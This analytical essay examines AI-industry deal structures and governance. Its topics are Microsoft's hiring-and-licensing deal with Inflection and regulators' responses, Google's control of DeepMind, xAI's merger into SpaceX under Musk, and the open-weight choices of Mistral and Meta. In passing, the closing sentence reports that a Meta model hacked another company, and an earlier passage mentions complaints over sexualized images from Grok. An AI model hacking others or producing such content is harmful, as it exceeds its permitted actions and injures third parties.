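The CMA blacked out the prices, but several news organizations reported them. The Information's *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* put Inflection's staff at 70. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* split the $650 million into $620 million for the license and $30 million for the promise not to sue. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including compensation for the people Microsoft hired.

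Inflection used the money to repay its investors, who also kept their shares. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, the first investors were to receive $1.50 for each dollar they had invested, and later investors $1.10. Even at the lower rate, repaying the $1.3 billion raised in 2023 would have taken $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Inflection therefore had to add a lot of its unspent cash.

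Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. It said it took the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. If so, much of the $620 million was in effect compensation to Inflection's investors for losing the team.

### How control can change without a sale

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer acquires the company along with its contracts and obligations, whereas in a hiring-and-licensing deal it gets the staff and the right to use their work, and the original company keeps its obligations. Inflection's shareholders had some say in the deal because Microsoft wanted them to sign the waiver and paid for it, but Pi's users had no say.

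Losing staff matters more for an AI developer than for a company that owns factories. The CMA observed that models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps improving them. Inflection still owned everything it had built but had lost nearly everyone who could build the next version.

According to Numeum's directory entry *Inflection AI*, the company describes its "public benefit mission" as using AI to improve human well-being and productivity. Any duty to pursue that mission stayed with Inflection's directors when Suleyman's team went to work for Microsoft, which had made no such promise to Pi's users.

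Those users kept their chatbot, and Microsoft said none of the agreements gave it their data. But Inflection announced a move away from consumers when it made the deal. In August 2024 it limited free messages to Pi, to save computing power while it developed products for businesses. It also let users export their conversations, which would help anyone who wanted to leave. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said few users would notice the limit, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024).

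The change of direction did not last. In a later post, Inflection AI said it focused on "human-centered AI" that helps people in their everyday lives. By July 2026 it had returned to consumer products with Pi Journeys, according to a summary on Note. The company has resumed its original purpose in some form, but the people who first promised it have worked for Microsoft since 2024.

#### Getting around a mission board

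A similar deal could get around a board meant to protect a company's mission. Suppose Harbor, the invented developer, has a board that can veto any sale of the company. Northgate offers jobs to 60 of Harbor's 70 researchers and $600 million for a non-exclusive license. The board can refuse to sign the license, but it can't make the researchers stay. If it refuses and 50 of them leave anyway, Harbor loses most of its team and receives nothing. The power to veto a sale would hardly help the board here, though it could threaten to sue over trade secrets, and Northgate might pay to avoid that.

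OpenAI's directors faced a version of this problem in November 2023, when Microsoft was prepared to spend about $25 billion on hiring the company's staff. Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but this is only a small deterrent because the shares carry only votes, so employees would give up no money by losing them.

### The UK decision

The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired a business. UK merger law applies to the acquisition of an "enterprise", which means some or all of a business's activities and need not be a separate company. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment, or hiring people on the open market does not count as acquiring an enterprise.

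Microsoft argued that it had only hired people, as any employer may. It said that each employee had chosen individually, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection also kept Pi and could do what it liked with it.

The CMA considered the substance of the deal more important than its form. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection agreed to the waiver, and almost the whole team then moved, with a license to use what it had built. Microsoft gained a group with shared knowledge, projects and ways of working, which it couldn't have obtained by hiring the same number of strangers. The team also continued at least its consumer work at Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without a license.

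Inflection's UK revenue was too small to give the CMA power to review the deal, so the CMA relied on market share. It measured visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. Microsoft's share and that of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, came to 60% to 70%, well above the required 25%. Pi added no more than five percentage points, but the law required only some increase. If the CMA had counted only Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, it might have had no power to review the deal.

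On September 4, 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared the deal, concluding that losing Inflection as a competitor would not substantially reduce competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, stood out mainly for its emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat and could have copied it if customers came to want it. Inflection had also begun offering its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had looked at them found them more attractive than established alternatives.

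A developer may therefore accept such a deal because it is weak, and an authority may allow the deal for the same reason. The CMA did not assess whether Pi's existing users would be worse off under a company with new staff and a different plan. Its broad definition of a merger also worried some lawyers. Ronan Scanlan, quoted by the law firm Steptoe (2024), warned that a "vast number" of companies might now have to work out whether their hiring could count as a merger.

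### Germany, the European Union and the United States

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also considered the deal a merger. *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring and the license together as a "de facto takeover". German law covers some deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, and this one was large enough. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users.

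The European Commission reached the same view of what the deal was, according to its statement published by IEU Monitoring (2024). The combined companies were too small to meet the EU's own thresholds, so the Commission could review the deal only if member states referred it. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that a national authority can refer only deals it has the power to review itself. The Dutch authority, ACM, had been concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new competitor, but it lacked that power and withdrew its referral request. Other member states did the same, and the Commission dropped the case.

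Of the three jurisdictions, only the UK had an authority that ruled on the deal's effects. In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation in June 2024 into whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid review. The agency has not announced a result.

### Later deals

A letter from Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) to the FTC and the Justice Department describes several later deals. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* covers three by the chip company Nvidia. All the deals below included a technology license except Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

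| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What happened to the company | Known inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all of about 70 staff | Turned to business customers, later back to consumers | UK cleared it; Germany and the EU lacked power; FTC investigated |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders | Continued without them | Informal FTC inquiry |
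| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | Not disclosed by the companies | Co-founders | Continued without them | Justice Department |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and other top staff | Lost major customers and cut jobs | None known |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | Cognition AI bought the rest | None known |
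| Nvidia–Enfabrica, September 2025 | More than $900 million | Chief executive and other staff | Continued | None known |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder, president and top engineers | Continued under new leaders | Justice Department |
| Nvidia–Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Job offers to 109 staff | Founders stayed and planned a new direction | None known |

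Groq designs chips for running finished AI models and competed with Nvidia in that market. After the deal, investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, about a sixth of what Nvidia had paid for the license and the people. The two figures are eight months apart and measure different things, but most of Groq's value appears to have gone to Nvidia.

Poolside, which built models for writing software, told investors in a letter that its deal with Nvidia was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Its three founders stayed, but Nvidia made offers to 109 people. Fewer than 115 had worked on Poolside's engineering and research, so the offers may have gone to nearly all of them.

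### The case for these deals

Speed is an obvious attraction of hiring a company's staff instead of buying it. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent dated March 1, 2024, and announced the deal on March 19. The CMA did not finish examining it until September, and by then a model that was impressive in March might have fallen behind.

Investors can also recover money from a developer that would otherwise fail. According to its letter, Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Poolside believed that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to build a model that rivaled the best, but that keeping up in 2027 would take a cluster far more than ten times as large. It plans to pass Nvidia's $6 billion on to its investors, who might have received much less if it had kept trying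 to build leading models.

Employees benefit from being free to change jobs, and Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from competitors was an important part of a free labor market. A strict rule could make it hard for a large firm to hire several people from the same startup. The law firm Torys (2026) advised AI investors to press for clear rules that distinguish such hiring from a merger that harms competition.

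The deals may even help competition if they strengthen a firm trying to catch up. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that competition among language models was intense and that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a competitor.

### The case against them

The senators argue that these deals let the largest firms absorb competitors without the scrutiny a merger would receive, which could raise prices and discourage innovation. Groq is a better example than Inflection, because Nvidia already dominated the market for chips that train AI models and was willing to pay $20 billion for Groq's technology. A company worth that much probably did not need rescuing, although it might still have struggled to compete with Nvidia by itself.

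The people left behind after such a deal can do badly. Weeks after its deal with Meta, Scale AI dismissed 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, which was its largest customer, and several other customers cut ties because they now saw Scale AI as part of a competitor. One investor compared Scale AI to a "gutted fish". Meta's 49% stake probably did more to drive these customers away than the hiring, so Scale AI's losses are not a reliable guide to what a license alone would do.

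The money also goes first to the company, whose board decides how much to distribute and to whom. Employees who don't receive an offer from the buyer may depend on that decision for any return on their shares. Engineers may be less willing to accept a lower salary in exchange for startup shares if they expect founders to leave when a large firm makes an offer. According to the law firm Proskauer, FTC commissioner Mark Meador has complained that such deals led people in AI to abandon their startups in 2025.

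### Proposals to bring the deals under review

US law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026). The requirement applies when a buyer acquires voting shares or assets, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group. Companies generally assume that hiring people and taking a non-exclusive license do not trigger this requirement. The authorities can still challenge an unreported deal, as Meador pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But by then the staff have moved and the competitor may be gone, and Ferguson told MLex that completed deals are hard to undo.

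Under an existing federal rule, the authorities must disregard any arrangement made to avoid the notification requirement and judge the deal by its substance. The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq may show how useful this rule is. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported that the department could seek fines but was unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. The department would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger even though Groq still existed and could license its technology to others. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

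In March 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on whether to change the notification rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable", and asks whether the rules adequately cover licenses and mass hiring. The agencies have not yet proposed a specific rule. They may also face a challenge in court. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued over the FTC's previous update to the notification form, and a judge struck the update down in February 2026. The FTC has appealed.

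Ferguson has meanwhile tried to persuade companies to report their deals. He told MLex that those that did would get "a fair shake", and that companies should "stop trying to come up with clever ways to get around the antitrust laws". He also said the FTC had become better at finding out about such deals before they closed.

In Germany, the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has suggested lowering the €400 million threshold to €300 million and considering a target's possible future business in the country, according to LexBlog. The lower threshold would not have affected the Inflection deal, which was already above €400 million. Considering future business might have made a difference if the authority had expected Pi to gain more users in Germany.

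## DeepMind under Google and xAI under SpaceX

A large firm that buys an AI developer, rather than just hiring its staff, takes on the developer's promises. As the owner, however, it may also control whoever could enforce them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, after DeepMind's founders negotiated conditions on the use of their technology. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so he kept control of xAI after the sale.

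### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to develop AGI, and Musk was an early investor. Google confirmed its purchase of the company in January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

Neither company has published the sale agreement. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and his statement is the best evidence of the agreement's limits on military use. At the time of the sale, The Information reported that Google would also set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson described a stronger term in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine 1843. His sources said that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology,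 if DeepMind ever created it.

That would have been a remarkable concession from a company that had just bought all of DeepMind. But it would have taken effect only once someone decided that DeepMind had built AGI, and it is unclear from public accounts who that would have been.

Google never announced who sat on the board. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a DeepMind safety council meeting that Musk and several of Google's leaders attended at SpaceX's headquarters. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, concluded that the council was worthless. He was not a neutral witness, but no public record shows that the board changed anything DeepMind did.

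### The talks on independence

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use because they feared leaving powerful AI under a single company's control, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). They also suggested a partial spin-off, according to Singh's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

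The reports do not give Google's reasons. Fudzilla guessed that Google wanted to control the technology, noting that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future. DeepMind's published accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, the year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent the laboratory. After covering such losses, Google had little reason to give up control just as the research was becoming valuable.

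DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They could resign, and other researchers might have followed, but they had sold their shares and could not outvote Alphabet. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, DeepMind's managers had no legal power to act, and Alphabet could refuse their proposal without anyone else's consent.

### What integration gave DeepMind

Google's ownership also gave DeepMind unusual freedom for almost a decade. According to Sifted, the laboratory ran largely independently, had access to Google's money and hardware, and did long-term research on subjects such as robotics, safety and protein folding. The protein work produced AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences. DeepMind published the code and weights of the second version in 2021, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. An investor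 who needed sales within a few years would probably not have paid for this research.

In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. ChatGPT had been out for five months, and Google wanted its researchers to work on the same models. Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. He lost the prospect of independence but gained authority over much more of Google's AI research. The laboratory can train its Gemini models on chips that Google designs and owns, and it doesn't have to raise money from a cloud provider that sells a competing model. Google can put the Gemini models into its search engine, phones and office software.

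A developer inside a large company also has to compete with other divisions for money and chips, and the parent company may favor projects that help its existing products. This was less of a concern for DeepMind while AI was a side project for Google than after AI became central to the business.

### Publication and the weapons pledge

DeepMind became more cautious about publishing after the merger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company could delay papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important, and that researchers had to persuade more people before publishing.

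AlphaFold shows how hard it is to separate concern about misuse from commercial interest. In May 2024 DeepMind offered the third version only through a server it controlled. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* notes that DeepMind had first consulted more than 50 outside experts, which suggests a real concern about misuse. But Alphabet owned Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind had spun out in 2021 to use protein folding in drug discovery, and full publication would have helped Isomorphic's competitors. After scientists complained, DeepMind released the code that November and let academic researchers request the weights for noncommercial use.

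In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive announced the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

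Time reported in August 2024 that almost 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. Google replied that it followed its AI principles, which it revised six months later. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in December the department began offering Gemini to its personnel.

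It is unclear whether this broke the 2014 promise, because nobody outside the companies has seen its wording. As Hassabis described it, the promise covered technology from DeepMind. Gemini came from a laboratory that combined DeepMind with Google Brain, which the promise had never covered. The merger made it much harder to say which technology the promise applied to, even if Google did not intend that.

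### xAI's changes of form

xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had also chosen unusual structures. xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. Nevada law required it to have its performance assessed each year by an outsider and to publish a report, according to The Decoder.

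xAI gave up this status after about a year. CNBC found from state records in 2025 that the change had taken effect by May 2024, and xAI had not announced it. Musk had sued OpenAI that February for abandoning its public purpose. He could answer that OpenAI was a charity that had accepted his donations, while xAI had taken money from investors who expected a profit. But xAI had given up its legal commitment to the public within months of his complaint.

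In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in exchange for shares. X gave Grok a large audience and a constant supply of new text, but it also brought debt. By February 2026, xAI owed billions of dollars and earned little, and much of its revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

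#### The merger with SpaceX

xAI and SpaceX signed their merger agreement on January 31, 2026, and completed it two days later. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records that xAI had a "sole director", who declared the deal fair and recommended it to the stockholders. SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously.

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. xAI's high-vote stock became SpaceX's high-vote stock, so its holders kept their extra votes. Employees and others who worked for xAI could instead take cash for some of their shares at $75.46 each, which implies a price of about $527 for a SpaceX share. SpaceX later split each share into five and sold new ones to the public for $135, equivalent to $675 before the split. At that price, the SpaceX stock was worth about 28% more than the cash.

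The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. The price was close to xAI's valuation of roughly $230 billion in January, when it raised $20 billion from investors. This is some evidence that the price was reasonable, but those investors did not have to decide how much SpaceX should pay.

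In a merger between two public companies that Musk controlled, independent directors would normally negotiate the price and shareholders would receive a detailed account of how they reached it. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, argued that completing the merger before the listing let Musk avoid most of this. Nevada law also helped him, because a plaintiff there generally has to show intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A Delaware court might require a controlling shareholder to show that both the price and the process were fair.

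xAI's stockholders could vote, and the agreement gave dissenters certain rights, which in a merger usually means demanding a court-assessed cash price. Grok's users had no vote. The agreement contains a clause headed "No Third-Party Beneficiary", the usual way to prevent outsiders from enforcing a contract, and has no article on safety or xAI's mission.

Tesla's shareholders had even less influence. In November 2025 they voted on a nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI, and it failed, partly because of how Tesla's rules treat abstentions. A few months later Tesla invested about $2 billion in xAI anyway, as The Deep Dive (2026) reported.

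### SpaceX's stock market listing

SpaceX sold shares to the public on June 12, 2026, and raised $75 billion. SpaceX (2026) later announced that the banks had used their full option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $86 billion. After the sale Musk had about 82.3% of the votes. Judging from the share numbers in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he owned a little under half of the company, including stock options.

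Musk's extra votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Since he holds most of the Class B stock, he cannot be removed unless he votes for it. He can also elect the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all the votes.

Anthropic's founders also hold a majority, but they cannot use it to choose the trust's directors. SpaceX has no mission board, so nobody there has a comparable right to choose directors against Musk's wishes.

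#### What a shareholder can do

A pension fund with $1 billion of SpaceX stock would find it hard to sue on the company's behalf if it believed Musk had moved a promising AI project from SpaceX to Tesla. SpaceX's charter lets him own competing businesses and gives up the company's claim to some opportunities that he might otherwise have had to offer it. SpaceX also requires shareholders to own 3% of the company before they can bring such a suit, so the fund would need allies with another $52 billion of stock. Anthropic's shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue over the company's public benefit duties.

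To put the matter to a vote, the fund would again need 3% of the voting shares, held for at least six months, and would have to solicit support from holders of 67% of the voting power. Musk could then vote the proposal down. A small investor who lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement could sue individually, but SpaceX's bylaws bar shareholders from combining their claims in a class action. SpaceX acknowledged that courts might reject some of these rules.

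Large investors complained before the listing. New York's state and city comptrollers and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, called the terms "novel and extreme" in a letter, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). In CII (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the combined effect of the voting and lawsuit rules. Four days after the listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group told the US securities regulator that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

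Investors who bought SpaceX shares could see the voting terms and accepted them. Musk had built the world's leading rocket company while in full control of it, and many buyers presumably wanted him to keep running it without interference. SpaceX warned that losing him could seriously harm the business. That risk is a sensible reason for an investor to accept his control, but Grok's users did not make that choice.

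### What SpaceX gave xAI

Musk publicly defended the merger on energy grounds, arguing that data centers on Earth could not supply AI's growing needs "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment" and that SpaceX could launch solar-powered ones into orbit. SpaceX told investors that it might begin launching them as early as 2028, but warned that the technology was complex and unproven. The more immediate benefit was financial, because xAI joined a company with an established business and could share in the money from its listing.

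Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to repaying debt held by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, X Corp and xAI investors, and to buying radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar. This left less than $18 billion for AI.

The merger also exposed SpaceX's other businesses to the cost of AI. The combined company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Its contract to rent computing power to Anthropic brings in $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is about four-fifths of the combined company's 2025 revenue. The contract makes xAI's data centers much easier to pay for, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

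### Safety and open weights at xAI

xAI published a draft framework for managing serious risks in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months. It missed that date and published a final version in August. In July 2026 *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* still credited xAI with only a draft, which was out of date, but its broader point was that xAI had published fewer rules for its models than its competitors had.

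By February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Ba announced his departure about a week after the merger, but several other founders had left earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the new owner caused him to leave.

In May 2026, AI safety nonprofits, some of them led by former OpenAI staff, warned SpaceX's prospective investors about xAI. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who worked on the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among leading developers. He argued that this exposed SpaceX to more regulation and lawsuits. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses by December 2025, some of which could come from complaints about sexualized images that Grok generated.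 The listing forced SpaceX to publish that figure, so in this respect outsiders learned more about xAI's problems than they could when it was private.

Musk kept some of his promises to release model weights, though slowly. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under a license that allows almost any use. In February 2025 Musk said xAI would generally release each model's weights once its successor was fully available. It released those of Grok 2.5 that August, more than a month after launching Grok 4, under a license that restricted using the model to train others. Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which would have been around the time of the SpaceX merger.

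### What each owner could change alone

| Decision | DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the laboratory | Google's management | SpaceX's management, which Musk leads |
| Whether to merge it with another unit | Google, as in 2023 | Musk, who can also carry a shareholder vote if the law requires one |
| What to publish | Google DeepMind and its parent | SpaceX |
| Who reviews safety | Google, which staffed the 2021 review board mostly with its executives | SpaceX |
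| Who could replace the parent's board | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Musk |

Google and SpaceX have similar power over their laboratories, but it is easier for one person to use that power at SpaceX. Page and Brin would have to agree with each other to impose a decision on Alphabet through their votes, and neither runs the company day to day. Musk has enough votes to impose a decision on SpaceX alone, and he also runs the company. He could change xAI's safety policy, stop releasing model weights and move its researchers to a different project without having to persuade anyone who could dismiss him.

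### Who could enforce the promises

If Google agreed in a contract not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, the people who signed the contract for DeepMind might be able to sue, but they would face practical obstacles. The founders who stayed worked for Google, and DeepMind itself could hardly sue the company that owned it. A court might also struggle to calculate damages for a founder whom Google had already paid in full. Even Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had a written merger agreement, could not sue on the company's behalf. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to enforce DeepMind's conditions.

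DeepMind developed an app called Streams that alerted doctors at British hospitals to patients with kidney problems. In 2016 it said it would never link the hospitals' data to Google accounts or services. In 2018 Google announced that its health division would take over the app, and it closed the panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind had set up. Critics considered this a broken promise, though Google said the hospitals would keep control of the data. The panel had no power to refuse the change, but the hospitals did, because they had their own contracts and Google needed new agreements with them. Five agreed in 2019 and one, Yeovil, declined.

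While xAI was a benefit corporation, its shareholders could have sued to enforce its public benefit duties, but Nevada law gave the public no right to sue. xAI dropped that status almost two years before the merger, so SpaceX had no such duties to take on. Musk discussed future open models in posts and interviews, not contracts, and SpaceX can decide to release no more of them. It cannot take back Grok-1, because people who downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them under the original license.

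## Mistral and Meta, and the choice between open and closed models

OpenAI published less about its models as Microsoft invested more, but Mistral and Meta, two developers known for open weights, don't fit that pattern. Mistral, a Paris company, has taken billions of euros from investors and still lets anyone download its largest model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, needed no outside investor for its AI, yet it keeps its best models closed.

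### Mistral's investors and its models

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped build Meta's Llama models. They presented open models as an alternative to the secrecy of the leading American developers. Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Mistral never planned to release everything openly, and in December 2023 it began selling access to a stronger model, Mistral Medium, without publishing the weights.

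On February 26, 2024, Mistral released a new flagship model, Mistral Large, which was also closed. The same day, it announced that Microsoft would sell the model through Azure and invest €15 million. Investors had recently valued Mistral at about $2 billion, so the investment would buy Microsoft less than 1% of the company.

The announcement caused anger in Brussels because Mistral and the French government had argued during negotiations over the EU's AI Act that strict rules for general-purpose models would hold back Europe's own developers, particularly those with open models. Negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, with lighter duties for many open models. Eleven weeks later, Mistral had a closed flagship model and an American partner. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said Mistral had played the regulators. The European Commission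 said it would look at the investment, and the UK's CMA decided in May that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

The later releases make it hard to blame Microsoft for the closed model.

| Date | Model or investment | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Anyone, for any use |
| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | Not released |
| February 2024 | Microsoft invests €15 million; Mistral Large | Not released publicly |
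| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Anyone, for research; commercial users needed a separate license |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Not released publicly |
| September 2025 | ASML invests €1.3 billion | |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Anyone, for any use |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Anyone, under Mistral's own license |

Mistral had kept a model closed before Microsoft invested, and it published the weights of its next Large model five months after the investment. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested almost 90 times as much as Microsoft and received about 11% of Mistral and a seat on an advisory committee. Three months after ASML's investment, Mistral released Large 3 under the same permissive license as its first model.

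This sequence shows that investment does not always lead developers to close their models. The effect may depend on the investor's business, because Microsoft and ASML wanted different things. A cloud provider like Microsoft can earn money by selling access to a closed model, while ASML sells no such access and loses nothing when Mistral gives a model away. But Amazon's cloud was also selling Mistral Large by April 2024, so Microsoft did not have even that model to itself.

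#### Large 4

Mistral trained Large 4 over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). It opened the model to API customers on October 6 and planned to publish the weights three weeks later, after developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities had tested it. Mistral could still correct or withdraw the model during those weeks. The company also continued training the model, which improved its scores in coding and cyber defense, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

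Mistral says it releases models openly to give developers and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". It calls this "sovereign AI", which is also its main selling point. A European ministry or bank that is wary of relying on an American company may pay Mistral to install and adapt a model on the customer's own machines, even though the weights are free.

Mistral also has less to lose by releasing its weights than the leading developers do. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published with Large 4, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of the tasks, though Large 4 beat the other open-weight models tested. Mistral would find it difficult to sell Large 4 as the best model available, but can market it as the best one whose weights customers can keep.

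### Meta's case for open weights, and its retreat

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and allowed most businesses to use Llama 2 that July. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version was nearly as capable as the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter, arguing that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025).

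The letter also gave commercial reasons. Meta had spent years building phone apps under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor again. If outside developers adopted Llama, their improvements would also help Meta. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not reduce its revenue as it would for a closed developer. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a simpler explanation from doubters, who said Meta had started late and wanted to weaken the leaders by giving away a powerful model.

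Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that Meta might stop releasing weights if its models' capabilities changed so much that doing so became unsafe. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an investor call that day, he said that his thinking had not particularly changed and that Meta had always kept some models closed (Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) interpreted the new wording as a business decision as well as a statement about safety.

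By then Meta had reason to reconsider. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed users in April 2025, and it was spending heavily on a new laboratory led by Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from Scale AI. The laboratory's models came out in 2026.

| 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | In Meta's own products, with a private API preview for selected users |
| August | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Open weights |
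| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed, through Meta's API and coding product |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, under Meta's own license |

At first Muse Spark was even less accessible than the paid models of Meta's competitors, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralized control of AI worried him more than the specific dangers others were discussing. His argument that fears about AI were exaggerated was less convincing because the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026)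 noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

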